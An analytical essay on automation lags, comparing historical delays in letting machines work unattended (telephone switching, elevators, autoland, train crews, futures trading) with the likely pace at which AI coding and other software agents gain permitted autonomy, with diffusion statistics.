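# Whether historical automation lags predict delays for software AI agents

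## Automation lags and the question they raise about AI agents

An automation lag is the time between when a machine can do a job at least as well as the people doing it and when people normally let the machine run unattended. The American telephone network shows how long the whole process of automation can take. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch for connecting calls in 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, did not finish replacing its operators with such machines until 4 June 1978 (Feigenbaum and Gross, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, 2021). A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software on someone's behalf, can go from supervised to unsupervised work when one user changes one setting. In Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a key press is enough, according to Anthropic's documentation. Many subscribers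 no longer need to press the key. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August, new sessions on most plans would start with an automated check reviewing the agent's actions in place of the user.

Policy depends partly on whether histories like the telephone's predict anything about AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that rules written for fast deployment may come too early, while rules that assume slow adoption may leave risks badly managed. The report gives examples of both fast and slow adoption. AI coding assistants came into wide use among software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training.

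### Agents and permitted autonomy

Researchers have no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Because OpenAI's definition requires independence, a system that stopped for approval before every step would not count as an agent. That is awkward for a study of delay, which would then have to leave out the time such a system spent waiting for its users.

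Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) avoids this problem by defining an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Under this definition, a shopping program that can place an order is an agent whether or not its owner has to confirm the order first.

Permitted autonomy is what people let a machine or agent do without someone operating it or approving each step. It is a property of the deployment, so the same model can have a lot of it in one office and none in another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a decision developers make separately from capability, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

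*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written from inside ExxonMobil, uses separate scales for what an agent can do and what the company authorises it to do. At level three of five on the authorisation scale, the agent carries out multi-step work, but people must approve its actions, be able to reverse them, or have some other means of limiting the damage. Unattended operation begins at about level four, where people set goals and limits beforehand but no longer approve individual steps. Authorisation depends largely on whether someone can undo a mistake. Engineers can reverse an agent's change to a code repository, but not a command it has already sent to an industrial chemical process. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at level three or below.

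### How to measure the lag

The feasibility date is the first date on which a machine could do the whole job, in real conditions, at least as well as the people doing it. The definition is strict because looser ones set the date too early.

A machine that does the main task of a job may not do the whole job. Telephone operators connected calls, but they also helped callers who did not know how to reach someone, timed the calls and wrote the billing tickets, so a switch that only made connections did part of their work. A machine can also do well in tests but poorly in real conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-software company Epic. It looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. During testing, one of its inputs had been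 whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that someone had already spotted the problem.

The best-known measure of agents' progress can't show that an agent meets the "at least as well" standard. The evaluator METR estimates the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time, but few employers would say that a worker who fails half the time can do the job. As Anthropic points out, METR's tests also take place in an idealised setting, where errors have no real consequences.

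The dates that Feigenbaum and Gross give for AT&T show how much depends on the choice of endpoints.

| Date | What happened | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Strowger invents the mechanical switch | Invention |
| Early 1900s | AT&T's trials yield no material savings and no better service than operators give | The machine is not yet good enough |
| About 1917 | Machines match operators on connection times and errors; AT&T starts recommending them for large cities | Feasibility date, for large cities |
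| 1919 | AT&T installs its first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia | First unattended switching at AT&T |
| 1930 | Dial reaches 32% of AT&T's network | Common, but still the minority |
| 1940 | Dial reaches 60% | Unattended switching is now normal |
| 1978 | The last exchange changes over, on Santa Catalina Island, California | Completion |

The story is famous for the 89 years between the invention and the last exchange. Dial passed half of the network somewhere in the 1930s, between 13 and 23 years after 1917. Only this shorter period, roughly a fifth of the longer one, is an automation lag in the sense used here.

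Even the 1917 date applies only to large cities. In small exchanges, the gains from mechanical switching stayed small for much longer. Yet a handful of independent telephone companies had adopted Strowger's system early, mostly for rural exchanges that had trouble staffing a switchboard around the clock. The alternative there at night was no service at all, so even a mediocre switch was an improvement. A technology therefore becomes feasible at different times in different settings. There is no reason to expect a single date for agents either, and an agent may be fit to fix software bugs unattended years before it is fit to manage a hospital's drug orders.

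Economists who study the spread of technologies use the term "adoption lag" for the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. An adoption lag can't substitute for an automation lag because it begins at invention, before anyone knows whether the technology works well, and can end when only a handful of people use it.

### Three delays that look alike

People may still do a job by hand for at least three reasons. These are hard for an outsider to tell apart, and arguments about AI often conflate them.

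The machine may not be good enough yet. This is a capability delay, and because it falls before the feasibility date, it is not part of the automation lag. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a gap between capability and reliability has been a major barrier to useful agents. Some people who expect very large effects from AI go further and argue that slow deployment is mostly a capability delay. They say that an AI system that really could do an employee's job could read a company's files and messages in minutes, and that the company could copy one it had already vetted, so it should be easier to take on than a new hire. If they are right, the automation lag has not yet begun for many jobs.

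A purchase delay occurs when the machine works but nobody has bought it. The reason may be the price, or the complementary investment (the reorganisation, training and new systems without which the machine does not pay off). AT&T, for example, had to change its numbering system, issue new directories and handsets, and teach its customers to dial. Purchase delays are easy to confuse with capability delays. Strowger offered his invention to the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T, which did not reply, according to the Richmond Fed. Bell's managers thought that human operators gave a flexible service which no machine could match, and the failed trials of the early 1900s suggest that they were partly right for a time, so Bell's lack of interest may not have been plain inertia. The small exchanges of the 1920s and later are a clearer example of a purchase delay. AT&T by then had a working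 switch and made its own equipment, but it had little to gain from installing the switch where few people made calls.

A permission delay begins when the owner has the machine but will not let it act alone, or when someone else forbids it. Zheng and colleagues gave a data-engineering agent already in use at their company a high capability rating but deliberately held it to a lower level of autonomy. Claude Code's users were in a similar position early in 2026. They had the agent running, but by default it asked for approval before every file change and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice.

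Automation lags combine purchase delay and permission delay, in proportions that vary from case to case. Feigenbaum and Gross explain AT&T's slowness mainly by organisational and economic obstacles. AT&T also needed regulators' approval to change its prices, but their account is largely about purchase delay. It is therefore of limited use for understanding agents, which many people already have on their computers. Cheaper equipment and a reorganised office shorten purchase delay, but they don't affect permission delay caused by a rule requiring a person's signature.

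### The inference from past machines to agents

The argument from history runs as follows.

1. People let past machines work alone only long after the machines could do the job.
2. AI agents resemble those machines in the respects that caused the wait.
3. So people will also hold agents back long after the agents could do the job.

Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, comes close to saying outright that historical automation lags predict delays for AI agents. Bryan imagines a farmer in 1885, when electric power and the motor car were arriving, who thirty years later would still have lacked many of their benefits. A tractor needed ploughs designed for it, wheels that fit the crop spacing, local dealers, a mechanic, bigger farms and somewhere to store the extra grain. AI agents "will not be any different", Bryan writes, and their benefits will trail their technical capability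 "perhaps by many years". The hardest of the five obstacles Bryan ranks is getting partners, vendors, customers and regulators to let the agent do what its owner wants. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect its economic effects to take decades.

Bryan makes an exception for chatbots, because a worker can try one without changing anything else in the organisation. Much of the disagreement over the second premise is about whether agents are more like chatbots or tractors.

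A record of machines that people trusted quickly would count against the first premise. Feigenbaum and Gross list some technologies that spread fast. Farmers took up hybrid seed corn quickly wherever it suited local conditions, and vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without much change in medical practice. These are weak counterexamples because none of them took over a worker's task. Automatic washers and dryers, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite as a simple case of automation, are a better counterexample because they replaced a discrete chore that few other tasks depended on. The historical cases are also a biased sample, since the telephone exchange attracts historians because it took so long, while a machine that people switched on and left alone in its first year gives them little to write about. If a fuller sample contained many such machines, or if careful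 dating shortened the other famous lags as much as it shortens AT&T's, the premise would lose most of its support.

The second premise is doubtful if agents lack whatever caused the old delays. At AT&T the cause was interdependence, because the operators' work affected nearly everything else the company did. Software that detects card payment fraud fits into an existing process and affects little else. An agent that negotiates supply contracts for a car manufacturer, one of Bryan's cases, needs information from across the company and the consent of people outside it. The premise could easily be true of the negotiating agent but not the fraud software. How quickly people loosen their control is also evidence. Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default on most plans in August, less than five months later. But that is one company's decision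 about one product, in a field where running the code shows whether it works, and Anthropic treats whether other fields will follow the same path as an open question. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people take time to change their habits even when a product becomes available to everyone at once.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion could be false, because something might shorten the delay this time. It would be refuted if, within a year or two of becoming able to do the work, agents were routinely working unattended in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. The conclusion is also too vague to test as stated, because "long after" could mean three years or thirty, and a government would prepare very differently for each.

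People who doubt the parallel claim three main differences. First, each user can decide to let an agent act on its own, whereas physical machines have often needed the consent of a single gatekeeper, such as a regulator, licensing board, platform owner or insurer. Second, an agent needs little new capital because it runs on computers that its users already own or rent. Third, an agent's errors are less visible than a machine's, since a wrong figure in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for months. This might speed up permission because nobody is alarmed, or slow it down because cautious people have no way to check the work.

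Four mechanisms, separately or together, could end the lag for agents as they have for earlier machines. An accident can convince the public or a regulator that the human operator was the greater danger. Labour attrition can leave few people to do the job by hand, as workers leave and employers do not replace them. A rule change can remove the legal requirement for a person. A competitive shock comes when a rival lets its machines run alone and does the work so much faster or more cheaply that others have to follow.

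## Case histories of machines that waited for permission

### Telephone switching

When AT&T began recommending mechanical switches for large cities in 1917, its engineers expected them to cut the need for operators by 70% to 80%. AT&T converted its last exchange 61 years later. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay at first to the rest of AT&T's business, which could not yet work with the switch, and later to the many towns that were too small for the switch to pay.

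AT&T wanted the machines because its operators could not keep up with big cities. A network of Q telephones has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a network of 45,000 has more than a billion. As a city grew, its operators had to learn more exchange names and reach across more of the switchboard. Most local calls passed through two operators, one who took the request and another who rang the number. Calls became slower to connect, and the number of operators grew faster than the number of customers. According to a 1930 forecast, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators.

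Replacing operators meant changing whatever had relied on them. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name and then give a four-digit number, but a dial sends only digits. AT&T matched letters to the digits so that callers could dial a three-character code for the exchange. Its engineers also had to build equipment that passed calls between automatic exchanges and those that still used operators. Some exchanges needed new buildings. The managers of AT&T's local companies doubted that the switches would be reliable or save money, and head office had to persuade them.

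The company eventually worked out a routine for converting a town. It installed the equipment, prepared the customers, hired temporary operators for the jobs about to disappear, and then connected the lines to the machine. Feigenbaum and Gross used mostly local newspapers to identify 688 cities that had converted by 1940, and census records to see how the workforce changed in the smaller ones. The number of operators fell by nearly half, and total telephone employment by 30%. Operators still handled long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies, and the companies took on more clerks and mechanics.

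Small telephone exchanges were automated last because automating them saved the least. If each possible connection costs c to serve by hand, a network of Q subscribers costs about ½cQ². A machine that lowers c to c′ saves ½(c − c′)Q², so a town with a tenth of a city's subscribers saves only a hundredth as much. Adoption fits this explanation well. By 1940, at least some automatic switching was in use in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th, and 7% of the rest. The last place to convert, Santa Catalina Island, had about 2,000 inhabitants. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but neither lasted long enough to explain the delay.

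Telephone conversions also took decades in Britain and Australia, where state-owned postal services ran the telephones, so AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly probably doesn't explain its slowness. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia opened its first in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1991. AT&T's 89 years are also counted to the closing of its last manual exchange.

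AT&T said it automated partly because of operators' wages and a shortage of suitable women, but Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs did not automate any earlier. The shortage seems to have come from AT&T's growth, which was greatest where the network was largest.

### Elevators

Miller (2026) observes in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap* that people who discuss automated vehicles sooner or later bring up the elevator. Henn told the usual story in an NPR radio report, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*. By 1900 there was an elevator that needed no operator, but passengers hated it and walked out to look for an operator. In 1945 New York's elevator operators went on strike and kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs. Building owners demanded a change, the industry worked to reassure the public, and automatic elevators became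 common after a wait of more than fifty years.

Miller had also repeated this story, but looked into it and decided it was not quite true. In Miller's account, 25 years separated the first elevator that could run itself from the first office tower that used one, and four ordinary forces, not the strike, ended the delay. Even 25 years probably overstates the delay, because the elevators of 1925 could not yet do everything an operator did in a busy office building.

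The operatorless elevators of 1900 were far from ready for busy office buildings. Lee Gray, an architectural historian, describes the early patents in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series for the trade magazine Elevator World. In an 1886 design, the rider had to keep a finger on the button until the car arrived. Andrew Coyle's 1891 patent application introduced floor buttons that needed only one push, as well as call buttons on the landings. But a switch under the car's floor disabled the landing buttons whenever someone was inside, so the elevator could serve only one passenger or group at a time. That was good enough for a private house, but it would have caused queues in an office tower during the morning rush.

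Otis, the leading elevator manufacturer, solved much of this problem in 1925. Gray recounts that on 21 May its engineers applied for patents on a system in which several cars worked together without operators. A car stopped for anyone going its way, only one car answered each call, and extra cars started up when demand rose. Miller counts the 25 years from this system.

Passengers still had to open and close the doors themselves. Gray lists eight steps in an ordinary ride, four of which were opening or closing doors. He says that owners typically did not install the system in high-traffic buildings. Otis already sold power-operated doors, but only for elevators with an operator, who closed them by moving a lever. Gray found no explanation for why the operatorless version lacked them. Automatic doors have to cope with people who run for them at the last moment, and Gray suggests that the doors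 of the time may have been too crude to use safely without an operator.

For tall buildings, Otis automated the driving but kept the operator. Under this system, which Otis called signal control, the car stopped by itself at the right floors, while the operator pressed the buttons and worked the doors. Popular Science reported in 1931 that signal control had begun as a slow system for apartment houses without operators and was adapted for tall buildings when they needed faster cars. According to *Otis Elevator Company*, a history published for the firm's centenary, elevators could already go faster than a person could control them, and automatic stopping allowed twice the speed of manual operation. As a further compromise, some owners used a switch that put an operator in charge during rush hours and let passengers run the car for the rest of the day.

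*The Evolution of Elevators*, an article by Nichols, an Otis engineer, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. The second date makes sense only for large commercial buildings, since operatorless cars had run in houses and apartment blocks for half a century. In October 1950 the California Company Building in New Orleans opened with four operatorless cars, according to Southeastern Architectural Archive's *The Autotronic Elevator* (2011). Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claims that its new electronic control made self-service practical in busy office buildings for the first time and cost only 2½% more to install than ordinary elevators. Otis had reason to promote a new product, but it was also admitting that its earlier systems had been inadequate for such buildings. But in May 1950 Joshua Shirley, an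 Otis construction supervisor who thought operatorless cars impractical where office traffic was heavy, applied for a patent on a system that would move the operators to a control room with television screens, according to Gray's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*.

The feasibility date for busy offices is therefore about 1950. The wait was 50 years if counted from 1900, 25 years if counted from 1925, and almost zero for the first new buildings if counted from 1950.

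The best evidence that passengers were nervous comes from after 1950. Gray's *Talking Elevators* describes a 1954 visit by *The New Yorker* to a new Manhattan office building with ten automatic elevators, one of which spoke to its passengers. The reporter found the public still wary. Most elevators going into large new buildings could run by themselves, but owners meant to keep operators in them until tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing". This was a true permission delay, which Westinghouse tried to shorten with a recorded voice, as did Otis with one it brought out in 1955. Fear may also have put off some passengers in 1900, as Gray told Henn. But it can't explain why office towers kept operators in the 1920s, because the elevators available then could not have coped without them.

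The strike is a poor explanation for the change. It began in late September 1945, and by the fifth day both sides had agreed to arbitration, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). *Skyscraper Strike Ends* (1934) reported that New York operators had also struck and won that year, but that strike did not bring about automatic elevators. After the 1945 strike the occupation kept growing. The Census Bureau counted about 87,000 elevator operators in the United States in 1940 and 97,000 in 1950, the highest figure in a series that starts in 1900. When New York's Woolworth Building modernised its elevators in 1947, it chose signal control, which still needed an operator in every car. Two years after the strike, its owners still could not buy a system that ran without operators. This evidence does not rule out that the strike encouraged Otis to finish such a system, or owners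 to order it once it existed.

A shortage of new buildings more likely explains the slow progress of the 1930s and 1940s. Office construction in New Orleans had been dormant for two decades when the California Company Building opened. Otis's orders in 1946 were 42% higher than in 1929, its previous best year, which the company attributed to pent-up demand. An owner usually chooses an elevator system when putting up a building or replacing worn-out equipment, so a better system spreads slowly when few people are doing either.

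Older buildings took longer to change. In November 1963 the president of the building workers' union said New York had 10,000 operators, down from 35,000 in 1950, according to Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The Empire State Building still had 100 operators. Its managers were about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 people, which implies a saving of at least $6,000 a year for each job. In 1927 an Otis representative had said an apartment-house operator cost about $1,000 a year, and prices less than doubled between then and 1963. This rough comparison suggests that rising wages were a major reason the job disappeared. For New York's offices as a whole, the automation lag was roughly ten years.

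Some passengers were still afraid of elevators without operators in 1963, but now they feared being attacked in one. Young women would not board an empty car until half a dozen others had joined them. Operators had provided some security by being there, although nobody had listed it among their duties, and a few newer buildings replaced it with television cameras watched by the doorman.

### Landing aircraft, sedating patients, crewing trains and trading futures

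Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s. On 10 June 1965 a British European Airways Trident arriving in London from Paris made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight, although the system controlled only the final levelling-out and the pilot still steered. French authorities certified the Caravelle for automatic landings in very poor visibility in December 1968, and the Trident reached the same standard in 1972. Pilots have since used autoland mainly in fog and made most other landings by hand. Little of this apparent lag of more than half a century comes from a refusal to trust the machine. Autoland follows a radio beam that other aircraft can disturb, so controllers have to leave larger gaps between arrivals, and in clear weather a landing by hand is just as good. Where the alternative was not landing at all, airlines adopted autoland within a few years,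 much as rural telephone companies had adopted automation for their night service. American airline regulations require at least two pilots, and landing is only part of what they do, so the arrival of autoland doesn't establish when the whole job could be automated.

Sedasys, a machine made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations, monitored their breathing and cut the dose if it faltered. An advisory panel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supported the device in 2009, but the agency turned it down in 2010, and many anaesthetists opposed it. The FDA approved it in May 2013, about four years after the panel's vote, for light to moderate sedation of healthy adults and only where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Even with approval, few hospitals bought it, and Johnson & Johnson stopped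 selling it in 2016. It is also unclear whether Sedasys ever reached its feasibility date, because the main trial compared it with older sedatives given by the examining doctor's own team, rather than with an anaesthetist using propofol.

American freight railways have argued with their regulator for years about whether a train needs a second crew member. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019. A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, and in April 2024 the agency issued a rule that generally requires two. By then the railways had installed positive train control, which automatically stops a train to prevent certain kinds of collision and derailment, and they argued that it made the second person unnecessary. But a system that can stop a train can't necessarily drive one. The mining company Rio Tinto has run ore trains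 without drivers in Western Australia since 2018, on its own lines through thinly populated country. Nobody has shown that this would work on the American network, which has many level crossings and mixed traffic. The rule may be prolonging an automation lag or forbidding something that is not yet feasible.

Futures traders kept shouting orders on trading floors, a method called open outcry, long after computers could match buyers with sellers. LIFFE, the London futures exchange, had traded futures on German government bonds, known as Bunds, since 1988. In November 1990 an electronic exchange in Frankfurt, the Deutsche Terminbörse, launched a rival contract. London kept most of the business for about six years, because traders get the best prices where most other traders already are. Frankfurt charged lower fees and could put its terminals in other countries, including the United States from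 1996. Its share passed half in 1997, which gave traders the same reason to move to Frankfurt that they had once had to stay in London. By the middle of 1998 almost no Bund trading remained on the London floor, and LIFFE closed its last trading pits in 2000. Its members had been able to keep electronic trading out of their own exchange, but they couldn't stop a rival from offering it. In Chicago, where the exchanges suffered no comparable loss, most futures pits stayed open until July 2015.

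### An accident, a shrinking workforce and an official finding

Accidents can delay automation. The Washington Metro's trains had run automatically between stations since the system opened in 1976, with an operator in the cab to work the doors and take over if needed. On 22 June 2009 a train under automatic control hit a stationary one, killing nine people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train. Metro switched its whole fleet to manual driving and did not restore automatic operation across the system until 2025. The switch gave limited protection, because manually driven trains still took their speed limits from the same kind of track circuit. It did give each train an attentive driver, but the operator in 2009 had seen the stopped train and braked too late.

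The accident lengthened this lag because the machinery was at fault. An accident caused by a tired driver might have strengthened the case for automatic control. An accident's effect on permission therefore depends on who or what people blame, and on whether they can readily return to manual operation. Metro could go back to manual driving within a day because it had kept an operator on every train. By the 1970s, few office buildings could have gone back to elevator operators in the same way.

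Locomotive firemen are the clearest case of labour attrition. Their main task was feeding the boilers of steam engines, and diesel engines made it unnecessary. Under a national agreement of 1937, the railways still put firemen on diesels, and the unions argued that they were needed as second lookouts. In November 1963 an arbitration board set up by Congress let the railways eliminate most firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, though the longest-serving men could stay until they retired or left. The dispute continued after the award expired, and a settlement in 1972 let the railways phase out the remaining posts as their holders left.

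According to the census, the United States had about 57,000 locomotive firemen in 1950, 39,000 in 1960 and 14,000 in 1970. Attrition worked here because it won the consent of those who could have blocked the change, though men with less seniority lost their jobs or had to move to others. It was also slow. Diesels, which needed no stoking, had largely replaced steam by the late 1950s, but railways were still paying some firemen more than ten years later.

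Airline cockpits lost their third crew member after an official inquiry. The Boeing 737 entered service in the late 1960s with more automation than earlier airliners, but at first it had a cockpit crew of three, partly because of the policy of the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA). By its own account, in ALPA's series on single-pilot operations, the union agreed to two only after rigorous testing had shown this to be safe. In 1981 it threatened to strike over a newer aircraft, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, which the Federal Aviation Administration had certified for two pilots. The government averted the strike by agreeing to appoint a panel, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

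The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) reported on 2 July that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that the FAA had been right to certify it. Aviation Week (1981) noted that the conclusion also covered future aircraft designed for two pilots. The report changed no rule, because the FAA had already given its permission, though people sometimes call it a ruling. The union had agreed to the panel, which answered its safety argument in public. About 13 years passed between the first 737s and the report, and the cockpit still had two pilots at the end of that period.

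### The cases compared

The table gives a feasibility date only where the evidence supports one. It also marks the several cases that involve only part of a job.

| Case | Feasibility date | End of lag | Who held the veto | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone switching, large US cities | About 1917 | 1930s, when most of AT&T's network was automatic | AT&T and its local companies | Investment as the switches improved and the cities grew |
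| Elevators in houses and small apartment blocks | About 1900 | Little or no lag | The owner | Nothing needed to |
| Elevators in busy offices | About 1950 | 1950s for new buildings, early 1960s for New York as a whole | Building owners, mindful of their tenants | New construction, modernisation and rising wages |
| Automatic landing in fog | 1968 to 1972 | Within a few years, with pilots supervising | Aviation regulators | Certification |
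| Sedasys | Disputed | Never; withdrawn in 2016 | The FDA, then hospitals | Approval in 2013 ended only the regulator's part |
| US freight trains with a smaller crew or none | Not shown for the main network | Still open when the 2024 rule was issued | The regulator and the unions | Nothing so far |
| Bund futures | About 1990 | 1998 | Members of the London exchange | Competitive shock from Frankfurt |
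| Washington Metro, driving between stations | 1976 | Automatic from the start, but manual from 2009 to 2025 | The transit authority | An accident reopened the lag; Metro later restored automatic driving |
| Locomotive firemen on diesels | Late 1930s | 1972 | The unions, by contract | Arbitration, then attrition |
| Third crew member in the cockpit | Late 1960s, disputed at the time | 1981 | The pilots' union | An official finding |

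The telephone and the elevator, which have the longest histories here, fit none of the four mechanisms for ending a lag well. No accident, rule change or rival forced AT&T to convert its exchanges or New York's landlords to dismiss their elevator operators. Labour costs mattered in both cases, but workers did not force the change by leaving. Owners automated one exchange or building at a time, when the machine became worth buying. Such lags have no dramatic end, which may be why a strike became part of the elevator story.

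The four mechanisms explain delays better where someone other than the owner could refuse the change. Unions could block the removal of the fireman and the third crew member, and exchange members could block the closure of the trading floor. Each delay ended when someone got around the veto or paid to remove it. Frankfurt got around the exchange members' veto, and the railways paid by keeping their longest-serving firemen on until they left. The airlines benefited from a panel that the pilots' union had requested. The delay for an AI agent may likewise depend on whether the person who wants to use it is also the person who can refuse it.

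### Why the remembered cases are the slow ones

The bias towards slow, famous cases can be large. Suppose ten machines become able to do a job, and nine wait one year for permission while one waits thirty. The average wait is 3.9 years. If the chance that a historian writes about a machine is proportional to how long it waited, the average wait among the cases in the history books will be about 23 years, even if every case is described accurately.

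A single case can also include both fast and slow adoption. Automatic elevators are known for being slow to reach office towers, but push-button cars went into private houses and small apartment buildings, which had no operator to replace, almost as soon as they worked. Some independent telephone companies also automated their rural exchanges long before AT&T did. If the table counted the buildings and exchanges that automated quickly as separate cases, it would show a short lag beside each long one.

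Fast cases outside the table are easy to find. Feigenbaum and Gross cite hybrid corn, which a farmer could try on part of a field without a gatekeeper's consent or much change in routine. It shows how quickly a technology can spread when little else has to change, but adopting it didn't involve deciding whether to let a machine run unsupervised. Automatic washing machines are a closer parallel, because owners leave them running alone. Banks' fraud-detection software is closer still, at least where it blocks a payment before anyone has looked at it.

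The elevator is also an unusual case to reason from, because automation eliminated the operator's occupation entirely. The economist James Bessen examined the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 census and found that automation had since eliminated only this one, as Quartz reported in *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*. Most machines take over some of a worker's tasks and leave the job in place, and the date when people stopped supervising the machines on those tasks is much harder to find than the date when an occupation vanished.

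Two kinds of omission make the typical wait look shorter than it is. Collections of successful automation stories are unlikely to include Sedasys, which waited for permission, got it and then disappeared. Lists of finished cases also leave out lags that are still open, some of which may turn out to be the longest. If American freight trains still have two-person crews in 2050, a list drawn up today will have left out one of the slowest cases. These omissions probably don't cancel the bias towards famous delays, but nobody has counted enough cases to say how much they reduce it.

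A fairer sample would start from a list of machines made before anyone knew how long each would be delayed, such as all the automatic equipment advertised in one year's trade magazines. A researcher would then look for the date when each machine could do the work in ordinary conditions and the date when its owners stopped watching it. The first date is harder to establish. The elevator's moved by half a century only after Gray studied patents and doors, and historians have studied few machines so closely.

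## Statistics on how fast technologies spread

Economists have yearly counts of how many people owned or used a technology, for more than a hundred technologies and most of the world's countries. Nobody has a similar list of the dates when people stopped supervising each machine. The counts are less biased towards famous delays than the case histories, because they include technologies such as dishwashers and synthetic fibres that weren't chosen for having a dramatic history. They can also be used to test two of the claimed differences between agents and older machines: that agents need little new capital, and that individual users can decide for themselves whether to adopt them.

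### The logistic curve

A new technology usually spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the share of American corn land under hybrid seed. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, treat this as the starting point for theories of how technologies spread. The curve is

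f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the final level of use, t₀ is the year in which use reaches half that level, and k is the steepness. The growth duration, which is the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of L, depends only on k. At 10% the denominator must equal 10, so e^(−k(t − t₀)) is 9 and t is t₀ − ln(9)/k. At 90% the denominator is 10/9, so the exponential is 1/9 and t is t₀ + ln(9)/k. Subtracting the earlier date from the later gives

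ΔT = 2 ln(9)/k = ln(81)/k ≈ 4.39/k

A technology with k = 0.16 therefore takes 27.5 years, and one with k = 0.61 takes 7.2 years.

Growth duration excludes the years a technology spends below 10% of its own ceiling. Because progress is measured against that ceiling, a gadget that levels off at 5% of households can have a shorter growth duration than electricity.

AT&T's dial telephones show how rough such a curve can be. They made up 32% of its network in 1930 and 60% in 1940. If the ceiling is 100%, those figures imply a k of about 0.12 and a growth duration of 38 years. But the curve also puts dial above 10% before AT&T had installed its first dial telephone. The Depression probably made growth unusually slow in the 1930s, and a curve fitted to only two points can't correct for that.

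### Which technologies spread fastest

In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) studied technologies from canals to social media to learn how fast climate technologies might spread. They started with 5,990 national series and dropped those that a logistic curve fitted badly, which left 1,750 series on 112 technologies, with a median k of 0.16. They also dropped any series with a k above 1, because they thought such growth implausible. A k of 1 means a growth duration of 4.4 years, so their sample contains nothing that spread faster than that. This makes it less useful for judging whether software agents could spread faster than past technologies.

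The table shows the median k for several groups of technologies, and the growth duration it implies to the nearest year.

| Technologies | Median k | Growth duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.16 | 27 |
| Digital | 0.26 | 17 |
| Infrastructure | 0.08 | 55 |
| Standardised | 0.19 | 23 |
| Customised for each user | 0.11 | 40 |
| Adopted mainly by individuals | 0.22 | 20 |
| Adopted mainly by firms | 0.16 | 27 |
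| Adopted by both | 0.12 | 37 |

The gap between standardised and customised technologies resembles Bryan's contrast between chatbots and tractors. If agents follow the historical pattern, standardised agents, such as coding agents sold by subscription, will spread much faster than agents customised for a single company.

Newer technologies also spread faster. k is about 0.02 higher for each decade later that a technology was first sold commercially. Greene and colleagues estimate a median k of 0.10 for their oldest technology, from 1743, and 0.61 for their newest, from 2011, which correspond to growth durations of 44 and 7.2 years. Taken literally, the trend implies that a technology launched today would have a growth duration of about seven years. But the newest technologies vary the most around the trend. The comparison may also be biased against older technologies, because statisticians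 in earlier centuries mostly recorded large and radical ones, whereas modern data include minor ones such as podcasting.

The "little capital" claim has some support. Greene and colleagues use "granularity" to mean how small and cheap one unit of a technology is, and they measure it by the unit's price when the technology was new. Cheaper technologies spread slightly faster. A tenfold lower price goes with a k about 0.02 higher, which would shorten a typical growth duration from 27.5 years to about 24. Price alone accounts for 7% of the variation in speed, and among technologies adopted mainly by firms, they found no link between price and speed. Low cost may speed the spread of agents that people buy for themselves, but history gives little reason to expect the same for agents that companies buy.

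The "individual users" claim has weaker support. Individuals adopted technologies faster than firms did, at a median of 20 years against 27, but individuals mostly buy small, cheap things. Once Greene and colleagues held granularity constant, individuals were slower than firms. In these data, the apparent advantage of individual users comes mostly from low cost, so low cost and individual users should not count as independent reasons to expect agents to spread quickly.

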